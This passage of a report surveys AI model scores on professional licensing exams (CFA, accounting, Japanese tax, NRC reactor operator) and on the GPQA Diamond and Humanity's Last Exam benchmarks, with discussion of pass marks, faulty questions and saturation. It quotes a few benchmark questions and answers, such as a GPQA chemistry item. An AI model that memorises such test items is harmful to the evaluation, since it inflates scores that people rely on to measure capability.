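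The Spanish exams had 147 questions on which the candidates' most popular answer was wrong. On average, 24% of candidates and 79.5% of the model set-ups answered them correctly, almost exactly as in the example. But the models' results varied widely across these questions, even though all of them were hard for people. All twelve set-ups were right on 77 questions (52%), while most were wrong on many of the others.

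This comparison probably exaggerates how much models and people differ. The twelve set-ups came from only four models, run with different prompts and, for GPT-5.2, different effort settings. Set-ups of the same model are likely to get the same questions right. If they always agreed, the example would have four independent attempts, and all four would succeed about 40% of the time (0.79⁴), much closer to the observed 52%. The simulation does not seem to allow for this, so 0.63 may be too high a standard. The correlation of 0.40 is still modest, and it stayed between 0.31 and 0.40 when the researchers changed which set-ups they included.

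A high score may mean something different for a model than for a human candidate, because the two may find different questions hard. A candidate who scores 95% probably missed the hardest questions. A model with the same score could have missed easier ones, so candidates' results would be a poor guide to the model's gaps. A hospital would have to look for those gaps directly, for example by testing the model on diagnosis.

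The Spanish results give some reassurance about basic questions. The models averaged 100% on the tenth of questions that people found easiest and 72% on the hardest tenth. Whenever at least 80% of people answered a question correctly, at least half of the set-ups did too. When models were wrong, they chose the candidates' most popular wrong answer 63.7% of the time, about as often as its popularity among people would predict. Their mistakes were therefore often ones that people also make, though the two groups did not always make them on the same questions.

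## Licensing tests in finance, accounting and reactor operation

Law and medicine suit language models because people have written a great deal about both and the exams involve little arithmetic. Exams for investment analysts and accountants require more calculation, and many of their questions are based on a long written case. US reactor operators study material that few people outside the industry write about. Scores rose steeply in finance and accounting too, but the evidence on reactor operators comes from one fairly small model.

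### The CFA exams and their unknown pass marks

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification, for people who analyse or manage investments, requires three exams. Level I has 180 separate multiple-choice questions with three options each. Level II has 88, in groups of four that share a written case, often with tables. Level III also uses cases, and about half of its questions need written answers. The CFA Institute, which sets the exams, doesn't publish past papers or pass marks, so researchers use mock papers and guess the pass marks.

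To set pass marks for *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2023) started from scores that candidates had reported on Reddit, which suggested an average Level I pass mark of 65% in December 2019 and 71.1% in February 2021. They settled on 70% for Level I, with at least 60% in every topic, and 60% for Level II, with at least 50% in every topic.

Other researchers adopted these guesses and added their own for Level III. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) used a pass mark of 60%, while Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, took 63% from an exam-preparation website. Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, give 63% in some places and 65% in others. The best models exceed all of these pass marks. But Palmyra-Fin, a model specialised for finance,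 averaged 63.4% in Shetty and colleagues' tests, so it would pass at 63% but fail at 65%.

### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

ChatGPT failed both CFA levels that Callanan and colleagues tested in 2023, with best scores of 63.0% on Level I and 47.6% on Level II. GPT-4 reached 74.6% and 61.4%. Its Level II pass was uncertain because the score was 1.4 points above the 60% pass mark, a margin well below the standard error of 3.7 points on 176 questions. Each question had three options, so a candidate who knew 42% of the answers could expect to reach about 61% by guessing the rest.

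Patel and colleagues gave the old models and six reasoning models the same newer mock papers, so the generations can be compared. The table shows how the models scored when asked to reason step by step.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
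| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

GPT-4 averaged 62.0% on CFA Level III, one percentage point below the assumed pass mark. All six reasoning models passed all three levels, and some did slightly better when told to answer directly. The highest scores were 97.6% on Level I (Gemini 3.0 Pro) and 94.3% on Level II (GPT-5). The paper's abstract wrongly gives 97.6% as the Level II score.

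Calculation was a weakness in 2023. Callanan and colleagues examined the Level I questions that GPT-4 answered correctly when replying directly but incorrectly when writing out its reasoning. Half of these errors came from missing knowledge and 29% from faulty calculation. Two years later, none of the reasoning models tested by Patel and colleagues missed more than one of 43 Level I questions on quantitative methods. Their Level I papers contained fewer calculations than the 2023 ones (22% of questions, down from 42%), but GPT-4 missed five of the same 43 questions.

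Long cases also became less of an obstacle. Level II prompts include the case, which makes them several times as long as Level I prompts. GPT-4 scored 11 points lower on Level II than on Level I, while GPT-5 scored only four points lower.

Ethics is now the weakest topic on Level II. GPT-5 missed four of 24 ethics questions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 missed 11 each. In one case, an analyst and his supervisor build an investment model for their own use and show it to their employer, who does not need it. They then sell it to another firm and tell their employer about the sale. GPT-5's answer was that both had broken the rules by not getting written consent first, but the official answer is that neither had.

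Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the questions or the answer key. One Level I question asks which statement is most accurate under Modigliani and Miller's first proposition, that a company's value does not depend on its mix of debt and equity. GPT-5 chose the statement that a higher cost of equity exactly offsets the use of cheaper debt, which follows from the proposition. The official answer, that shareholders demand a higher return as debt grows, is what textbooks usually call the second proposition. The 12 Level III questions on performance measurement also look odd, because the reasoning models got between 42% and 75% of them wrong, while GPT-4 got 33% wrong.

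### Who marks the written answers

The written scores in the table are less certain than the others because another AI model, o4-mini, marked the answers. Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score rose from 86.6% to 92.0% when it showed its reasoning, but Patel and colleagues warn that AI models tend to favour longer answers when marking.

Shetty and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and a certified human grader mark the same 989 Level III answers from 23 models. The two gave identical marks about 70% of the time, and GPT-4.1's scores were on average 5.6 points lower than the human's. The gap was largest for GPT-4.1's own answers, which it scored 14.1 points below the human. The rankings also differed, with GPT-4.1 placing o4-mini first and the human placing Gemini 2.5 Pro first. Each model wrote three answers and submitted the one it rated highest, an advantage candidates don't have.

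The written answers also separated the models better than multiple choice did. Reasoning models beat the others by about four points on multiple choice and by 13 points on the essays when a human graded them.

However, comparing written scores between studies is risky. GPT-4o scored 46.2% in a 2024 study that Patel and colleagues cite, and 66.7% in their own. They attribute the difference to new mock papers and a later version of the model.

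### Larger finance tests in 2026

Models scored lower on two 2026 benchmarks, though much of the difference is probably due to flaws in the tests. *FINESSE-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.8%, 91.8% and 82.4% on questions modeled on CFA Levels I, II and III. GPT-5.4 scored 14 to 19 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.2, at each level, which suggests a problem with its settings or answer format.

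*FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,198 practice questions for the CFA exams and for a similar qualification, Financial Risk Manager. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.3% overall but only 71.7% on CFA Level II. About a quarter of the questions were missing a case, table or chart that a candidate would need. The missing material probably explains most of the low Level II score, because GPT-4o scored 17 points lower on Level II here than in Patel and colleagues' tests.

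All 17 models missed the same 47 questions that included everything needed to answer them, so missing text does not explain every failure. The models may share some misconceptions, or the answer key may still contain errors even though reviewers with finance qualifications checked every question.

### Accounting and tax

One of the first accounting tests, *GPT as Knowledge Worker* (2023), used material from the US exam for certified public accountants (CPAs) and gave the models no worked examples. Later that year, other researchers found that ChatGPT failed accounting certification exams but GPT-4 passed when given worked examples and a calculator.

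Tax remained difficult for longer. *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 86.7% in auditing and ethics on India's intermediate-level exams, but only 20% in both taxation and cost accounting. The percentages imply about 15 questions per subject, which is too few to measure small differences, but the gap between 13 right answers and three is much too large to be chance.

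The most recent results come from Japan. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 models on six finance exams from May to August 2026. All six exams came after every training cut-off that developers had stated, though most developers had not stated one. The table shows five of the models. The first four columns show results without tools. The last column shows each model's best result from two or three agent programs, with access to the web and a computer terminal.

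| Model | CPA, first stage | Advanced bookkeeping | Tax accountant | All six exams | All six, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 100% | 79.4% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.7% | 93.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.5% | 98.2% | 60.7% | 88.8% | 94.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 84.2% | 96.8% | 48.1% | 83.4% | 92.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 56.6% | 80.4% | 23.6% | 57.7% | 87.6% |

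The bookkeeping exam is almost entirely calculation, and the best models no longer seem to need a calculator. They are weakest on the tax accountant exam, which requires essays and long calculations in 11 subjects. Across all the exams, most failures came from missing knowledge and few from arithmetic errors. Models often explained the purpose of a legal provision correctly but could not list its requirements.

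With web access, models most often consulted the government's database of laws. Web access helped the weaker models most. GLM 5.3 Flash gained 30 points, while Claude Fable 5, which already answered most questions correctly without it, gained less than one. The study gives no human candidates' scores for comparison, and the 97.1% CPA result covers only the multiple-choice first stage, so it does not show that a model would pass the full exam.

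Domestic law was also a weak point on Japan's veterinary licensing exam. JST's *GPT achieves 92.9% accuracy on the National Veterinary Licensing Examination* (2026) reports that o3 scored well above the 60–70% pass mark, but did worse on questions about Japanese regulations and on those with images. A shortage of local training text may therefore lower a model's score without preventing a pass.

### The reactor operator exam

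The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators. Until 2021, candidates took a fundamentals exam with 50 four-option questions on reactor physics, plant components and thermodynamics. The pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that can run on one workstation, on 14 of these exams. The model has 31 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

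The model answered 51.94% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exam papers. The researchers then tried retrieval, in which a program searched US Department of Energy handbooks for relevant passages and added up to four of them to the prompt. They also tried fine-tuning, training the model further on 3,577 questions from the NRC's public question bank, with step-by-step explanations written by a stronger model.

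| Model | No handbook passages | Passages of fixed length | Passages divided by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9%, 0 of 14 passed | 62.3%, 0 passed | 64.6%, 0 passed |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6%, 4 passed | 79.8%, 8 passed | 77.6%, 5 passed |

Fine-tuning helped more than retrieval, and retrieval added less after fine-tuning. The model's eight passes out of 14 are about what one would expect from its average of 79.8%, since a candidate with that chance of answering each question correctly would get at least 40 out of 50 a little over half the time. Hwang and colleagues therefore describe the model as close to the standard but not reliably meeting it. Even a reliable pass would demonstrate only general engineering knowledge, and operators must also pass a written exam on their own plant and an operating test.

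Overlap between the training and exam questions could have inflated these scores, because the NRC takes 40 of the 50 questions on each paper directly from its bank. The researchers removed exact matches from the training questions. They also rescored the best version without 93 exam questions that closely resembled one in the training set, and its average stayed at 79.8%.

### Why reactor questions might be harder

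Hwang and colleagues give three reasons why results from law and medicine might not carry over to reactor operation: the web contains far less text about it, many questions depend on a diagram, and nuclear plants often cannot send data to an outside company. The last reason explains why they chose a small open model, but not why the questions would be hard. They also note that their model is much smaller than those that produced the best-known bar and medical results.

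Scarce training text is a more plausible cause of the low starting score than diagrams or model size, and the gain of 10 to 13 points from the handbooks supports it. Diagrams do not explain the score, because the original model got 71.3% on questions with images and only 47.2% on those without. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a 9-billion-parameter model scored 91.9% on MedQA in September 2026. The study can't establish how much the scarcity of text matters. The fine-tuning explanations may have taught the model new facts and also how to work through questions step by step, and the study included no frontier model.

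The finance results fit the same explanation. When Lin and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 retrieved financial formulas and methods, it corrected 505 wrong answers but changed 538 right answers to wrong ones. Retrieval seems to help most when a model lacks the knowledge, as with Japanese tax law or reactor engineering, and can distract a model that already has enough. This comparison is rough because the studies used different retrieval methods.

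### How quickly scores rose

On the exam papers Patel and colleagues used, the lowest error rate on CFA Level I fell from 19.1% with GPT-4 to 2.4% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, a factor of eight in about two and a half years. It fell by a factor of five on Level II and by a factor of only 2.5 on the multiple-choice half of Level III. The lowest error rates on bar multiple-choice questions and MedQA fell by a factor of about four over three years or slightly more.

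This does not show that models learned finance faster than law or medicine, because the periods and models differ. GPT-4 had also already reached 86% on MedQA, where faulty questions could account for a larger share of the few remaining errors. Accounting has no comparable series because researchers used exams from different countries. The reactor study cannot be used to estimate a yearly rate, because its 28-point gain came from adapting a single model.

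## GPQA Diamond, a graduate science test

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Licensing exams set a minimum standard for beginners, but GPQA's questions are hard even for people with a doctorate in the subject. AI developers mostly use Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the test came out in November 2023. Three years later the best score was 96.3%, and at least one tester had stopped running it on new models.

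### How experts wrote and checked the questions

David Rein and colleagues at New York University paid experts almost $100 an hour on average to write four-option questions in their own fields. A second expert from the same field tried each question, the writer could then revise it once, and a third expert tried the revised version. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried each question, with unlimited web access.

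Right answers earned the outsiders large bonuses, and they spent over half an hour on the average question. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they still got only 34% right, nine percentage points more than guessing would give.

A worked example on *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, suggests why searching didn't help much. A chemist leaving the lab complains that "my compounds are on top of each other", and the candidate must say what this probably means. The answer is that the compounds have similar polarities. Chemists often separate a mixture by letting it travel along a surface, and compounds of similar polarity travel about the same distance. Someone who searches for the phrase has to work out which technique it refers to, but a person who has separated compounds this way will understand it at once.

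GPQA cost about $120,000 to make and has only 448 questions, far fewer than MMLU, whose questions came from free online sources.

Rein and colleagues included a question in Diamond if both expert checkers chose the official answer and no more than one of the three outsiders did. They also accepted questions that one of the two experts got wrong, if the mistake was clearly the expert's own.

### Which expert score to use

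Four different figures circulate as the expert score on GPQA, and two of them do not come from Diamond.

The expert checkers chose the official answer 65% of the time on the full set of questions, before any filtering. The researchers read the checkers' comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had admitted or described a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement gives 65 + 0.25 × 35, or about 74%. No group of experts scored 74%, so the figure is better read as an estimate of the share of questions with a sound answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes it as a score that leaves out flawed questions, but the adjustment counts errors the experts acknowledged as agreement with the official answer.

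The checkers scored 81.3% on Diamond alone. This figure is too high to be a fair baseline, because their answers helped decide which questions were included. Suppose every expert had a 65% chance of answering any question correctly, and a test kept only the questions that two checkers both got right. Those checkers would score 100% on the test, but a new expert would still be expected to score 65%.

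Diamond's rule is looser because it allows some questions that one checker missed. If both checkers were right on *x* questions and only one was right on the other 198 − *x*, their score is (198 + *x*)/396. A score of 81.3% means *x* is 124, so one checker must have missed each of the other 74 questions.

Experts who had no part in choosing the questions provide a fairer baseline. OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to take Diamond in 2024. *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), a scientist's blog post, gives the widely quoted figure of 69.7% for expert performance. This is consistent with *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, a news report reposted by HumanProgress, in which OpenAI put its experts' score at just under 70%. These experts scored only about five points higher than the checkers had on the unfiltered questions. The two groups may have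 differed in ability, but the comparison suggests that selection accounts for most of the rise from 65% to 81.3%.

| Score | Who answered | Questions | Passed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Skilled outsiders with web access | Wider set | GPT-4 (39%), tested November 2023 |
| 65% | Expert checkers | All questions collected | o1-preview (73.3%), September 2024 |
| 69.7% | PhD experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | o1-preview (73.3%), September 2024 |
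| 74% | Expert checkers, with admitted mistakes forgiven | All questions collected | o1 (77.3%), September 2024 |
| 81.3% | Expert checkers | Diamond | o3 (87.7%), December 2024 |

The expert figures differ by up to 16 points, but models passed all of them within about three months, so the choice of baseline hardly affects when models overtook experts on these questions. It affects the size of the lead much more, since a score of 96.3% is 15 points above Diamond's own checkers and 27 above OpenAI's experts.

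Even professional testers often mix up these figures. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the company Artificial Analysis, gives 65% for experts and 34% for outsiders as if both were scores on the 198 Diamond questions. The 34% can't be a Diamond score, because no more than one in three outsiders answered any Diamond question correctly, so their average could not have exceeded 33.3%.

The blog post also argues that beating 69.7% does not make a model superhuman, because nobody expects a biologist to do well on physics questions. This is a fair warning, since OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether each expert answered only questions from their own field. But the post then estimates that scientists score about 55% outside their field, assuming they get everything right within it. That assumption is hard to accept, because the original checkers scored 65% on the wider set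 while working in their own fields. A team of a biologist, a chemist and a physicist would be a more demanding comparison than a single expert, but it would probably not score 100% either.

### The climb from 39% to 96%

The table compares scores reported by developers or other early testers with scores from Vals AI's own runs. Each date is when the model was released or announced, except GPT-6 Astra's, which is the date of Artificial Analysis's list.

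| Date | Model | Reported score | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 28% | 30.6% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | not listed |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| December 2024 | o3 | 87.7% | 84.1% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 91.7% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 95.5% |
| November 27, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | not listed |

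GPT-3.5 scored barely better than random guessing. GPT-4's 39% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that could solve 19% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score the same.

Progress was then fairly slow until the autumn of 2024. Andrew White, a chemist at the non-profit FutureHouse, said that observers had been surprised and disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at supporting scientific work since GPT-4, and that o1 had changed this. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1, when allowed to reason at maximum length, scored almost 27 points more than GPT-4o.

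That jump was very uneven across subjects.

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

OpenAI's overall scores are consistent with these subject scores only if about 43% of Diamond is physics, 47% chemistry and 10% biology. Biology would then have about 19 questions, and o1's gain there would be only one or two of them. Physics contributed a little over half of the total gain. In chemistry, the largest subject, o1 scored below the experts' overall average. Without the experts' scores by subject, it is unclear whether o1 beat chemists at chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that the result showed only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

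o3 passed the checkers' 81.3% three months later. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, identifies it as the first model to do so. Scores went above 90% in the second half of 2025. A new company called Autopoiesis reported 92.4% in August for a system it had not released to the public, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 93% in November. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also gives 93% as the best score of that year.

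Reasoning models made the largest single jump, but models that answer without a long reasoning phase also improved a great deal. In Epoch AI's runs, listed in the blog post, GPT-4o scored 49% in August 2024 and GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 67% in April 2025. Vals AI later measured 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on and 79.6% with it off, and the lower score was six points above its result for o1. This resembles the LSAT results, where newer models kept most of their advantage over GPT-4 without the reasoning phase.

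High scores also became cheaper. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 91.7% in Vals AI's test, 18 points more than o1, although its listed prices are 1/75 of o1's for input and 1/50 for output.

### Whether developers' own scores hold up

Developers have an incentive to report the best score they can get, for example by having a model answer each question many times and counting only the most common answer, without disclosing it. Epoch AI looked for signs of this by comparing the published Diamond scores of eight developers' models with scores from its own runs.

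| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. (Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed.)

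The comparison is good evidence against gross exaggeration, but it could easily have missed a small bias. Epoch AI's standard errors are two to three points, so a difference had to be about four to six points to count as significant. Most of that error seems to come from which questions happen to be on the test. Epoch AI typically ran each model 16 times, so chance variation between runs would add less than one point. But both sides used the same 198 questions, so the choice of questions doesn't matter here and the threshold for significance was too high. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, by 1.4 points on average. That could be chance, or developers might choose slightly more favourable settings.

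Test settings can affect scores far more than this. Beebom's *Google’s Latest Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Is a Benchmark Beast* gives 94.3% for that model, close to Vals AI's 95.5%. But in *The Metanym Game* (2026), a paper that used Diamond to check a new benchmark, the same model scored only 80.8%. Its score fell to 77.3% when the researchers counted only replies that ended with an explicit answer.

Shorter reasoning may explain part of the gap, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.8% in the same paper, almost the same as in Vals AI's run with reasoning off. Scores for a single model varied by 18 points between testers, about as much as the best score rose between o1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A series of scores is much easier to interpret if one organisation ran all the tests.

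### How many questions are faulty

Diamond's selection rule removed most of the doubtful questions, but probably not all of them, because two experts can agree on a wrong answer or reach the official answer for a bad reason. The share of Diamond questions with sound answers would be 100% if that never happened, and about 74%, as in the unfiltered set, if the selection had not helped at all.

Models' later scores make the lower end of that range very unlikely. As with MMLU, the ceiling for a candidate who relies on knowledge and lucky guesses is 1 − 0.75*f*, where *f* is the share of faulty questions. Under that ceiling, a score of 96.3% requires *f* to be at most 4.9%, or about ten questions.

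The real number could still be higher, because candidates can often guess the intended answer to a badly written question. In one question about quantum computing, an expert checker pointed out that the writer had misused a technical term, and a physicist later found a mistake in a formula but could still identify the intended answer. Another checker, who admitted to a careless mistake on the question, said that a solver could have found the answer by ruling out the other options. Models may also be good at guessing what a careless writer meant, so once a model has answered nearly all the sound questions, further gains may partly reflect that skill. The model may also have memorized some answers, since the questions have been public since 2023.

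Direct checks have found a few suspect questions. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) identified two Diamond questions on which all seven of its model runs gave the same answer, and that answer differed from the official one. A manual check of one of them found independent support for the view that the official answer is wrong. Manual checks of two other doubtful questions found that one was ambiguous and the other listed the same wrong option twice. The paper warns against treating the models' agreement as proof of an error, since models can share a gap in their knowledge.

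*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to find questions on which stronger models do unexpectedly badly, and flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it covered (3.6%). On these questions, weaker models answered roughly at random, while stronger ones tended to choose the same plausible wrong option. The researchers treated the official answers as correct because they thought only specialists could judge them, and suggested that the models had chosen options designed to mislead non-experts.

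A wrong official answer would produce the same pattern. One flagged question appears to be about research strategy. The models' most common "wrong" answer is to analyse all the forms a molecule can take, starting with those most likely to be biologically active. Experts could reasonably disagree about this strategy.

This evidence suggests that perhaps five to ten questions are faulty. That is a small share of the test, but GPT-6 Astra misses only about seven questions on average, so we can't tell from its overall score whether its errors come mostly from gaps in knowledge or mostly from flaws in the test.

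### What half a percentage point is worth

Each Diamond question is worth 1/198 of the total, or 0.505 percentage points. When Vals AI last updated its ranking on September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The 0.75-point lead of first place over third is therefore 1.5 questions. (The half questions probably arise because Vals AI uses two prompts, one with worked examples and one without, and averages the results.)

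The standard error of a 95% score on 198 questions is about 1.5 points, or three questions. The top 15 models in Vals AI's ranking are within 2.8 points of one another, so the test gives little basis for ranking them. Artificial Analysis' list has the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at its "xhigh" effort setting and 96.1% at "max", a difference of less than half a question, which is too small to show that extra reasoning made the model worse.

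The ceiling also makes straight-line forecasts unreliable. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (December 2025) compared GPT-4's 39% in November 2023 with GPT-5.2's 92%, a gain of 53 points in 25 months, or 2.1 points a month. A straight line through the two scores passes 100% in early April 2026 and reaches about 116% by late November, when the best listed score was 96.3%.

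Although the rise fell short of the line, the share of wrong answers dropped from 8% to 3.7% over those eleven months, a large improvement for a model that was already making few mistakes. If several of the questions are faulty, the relative improvement on sound questions was even larger.

A straight-line forecast made in mid-2024 would have erred the other way, predicting too slow a rise. In Epoch AI's runs, OpenAI's best score rose from 36% for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 49% for GPT-4o in August 2024, or about 0.8 points a month. At that rate, OpenAI's models would have reached 76% in the summer of 2027. The version of o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024 scored 76% in Epoch AI's test at medium effort. Forecasters who predicted MATH scores in 2021 also predicted too slow a rise, because new methods produced a jump that was absent from the earlier data.

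### Why testers moved on

Vals AI has archived Diamond and no longer runs it on new models because scores have saturated. Its 138 earlier results, which range from 27% to 95.45%, remain online and are still useful for comparing weaker or older models. Artificial Analysis still publishes Diamond scores, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the test as a legacy evaluation, and the company's main index of nine tests excludes it.

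Epoch AI's newsletter *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" after a remarkably long useful life. It treats GPQA as typical of tests that are text-only, are easy to mark and take human experts at most a few hours, and argues that test makers now have to give up at least one of these properties. In one example of such a test, Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40% right, and an informal trial suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.

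OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark covers the same scientific subject matter as GPQA but uses different tasks. It includes 60 research problems written by scientists with PhD-level training, each with a ten-point marking guide. An answer counts as correct if it earns at least seven points. GPT-5.2, which had scored 92% on GPQA, solved 25% of these problems. It scored 77% on 100 short-answer questions at the level of international science olympiads.

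The research score is low partly because OpenAI's staff discarded some tasks that the company's own models could already solve. A language model also marked the answers, which adds some uncertainty. Even so, 25% is low enough to suggest that a near-perfect score on Diamond leaves a lot of scientific reasoning untested. Each Diamond question lists the correct answer among four options, while a scientist usually has to work out what the possible answers are. Humanity's Last Exam keeps closer to the exam format, with much harder questions.

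## Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test of 2,500 questions in more than 100 academic subjects. It includes only questions that the leading models of 2024 failed, so no model reached 10% at its launch in January 2025. During 2026, scores rose to 57% without tools and 65% with web search and code. Better models can still score higher on HLE, unlike on MMLU or GPQA Diamond, but it is unclear how much higher because experts dispute many of the official answers.

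### How the organisers collected the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, built HLE with Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center and led the work on MMLU, had the idea after a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought tests like MMLU were too easy, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

The organisers asked experts around the world for questions and offered $500,000 in prizes. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) reported in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in Nature, that the best 50 questions earned $5,000 each, the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. One of them, Tung Nguyen,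 a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, wrote 73 of the 2,500 questions, according to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026).

Mathematics makes up 41% of the test, and no other subject area exceeds 11%. Multiple-choice questions with at least five options make up 24%, and the rest need a short exact answer. About 14% of the questions, including some of each type, include an image. A language model checks whether each reply matches the official answer, and the organisers used o3-mini for this in their own tests.

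One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another asks for a translation of an inscription in Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone. Some are closer to trivia. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) cites one that asks for the name of Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology.

### What the filter does to early scores

Before human reviewers saw a question, the submission site tested it on several frontier models. Every question went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if no more than one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess.

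Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit questions. In roughly four out of five, the models did too well for the question to qualify, which left about 13,000 questions. Contributors could reword a question and try again, so some attempts were repeat tries at the same question. Reviewers with graduate degrees cut the 13,000 to the 3,000 that the organisers first released, according to Scale AI.

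The launch scores therefore show how models did on questions that they, or models much like them, had already failed. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. These scores are above zero because a model can give a different answer on a second try, and because some guesses are correct. A program that picked at random on the multiple-choice questions and left the others blank would score up to 4.8% (24% × 1/5), more than three of these four models. The organisers warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

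The filter can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally good models can each answer 300 of 1,000 candidate questions, and knowing which ones the first can answer doesn't help predict which ones the second can. If the test maker drops the 300 that the first model can answer, the first model will score 0% on the remaining 700, while the second will score about 30%.

Real models resemble one another, so the effect on HLE should be smaller. DeepSeek's R1 was not one of the filter models, yet it scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, barely more than o1 did on the whole test. Claude 4 Sonnet, released a few months after the launch, scored 7.8%. These early results suggest that models probably gained a few points at most from not having been used to filter the questions. That matters for a rise from 4% to 8% but can explain little of the later rise above 25%.

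### Scores with and without tools

HLE's questions and answers are public, so a model with web access might find an answer instead of working it out. As part of the April 2025 revision, which reduced the test to 2,500 questions, the organisers tried to remove questions that a search could easily answer. They looked for questions that models answered correctly only with search, then checked each by hand. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* describes the revision.

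Published lists often mix the different kinds of run. On There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*, for example, xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both score 44.4%, but only Grok had tools. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes such lists for also mixing scores on the full test with scores on the text-only questions.

| Date | System | Without tools | With tools |
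|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | | about 26% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | | 44.4% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 41.0% | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, newer version | 48.4% | |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |

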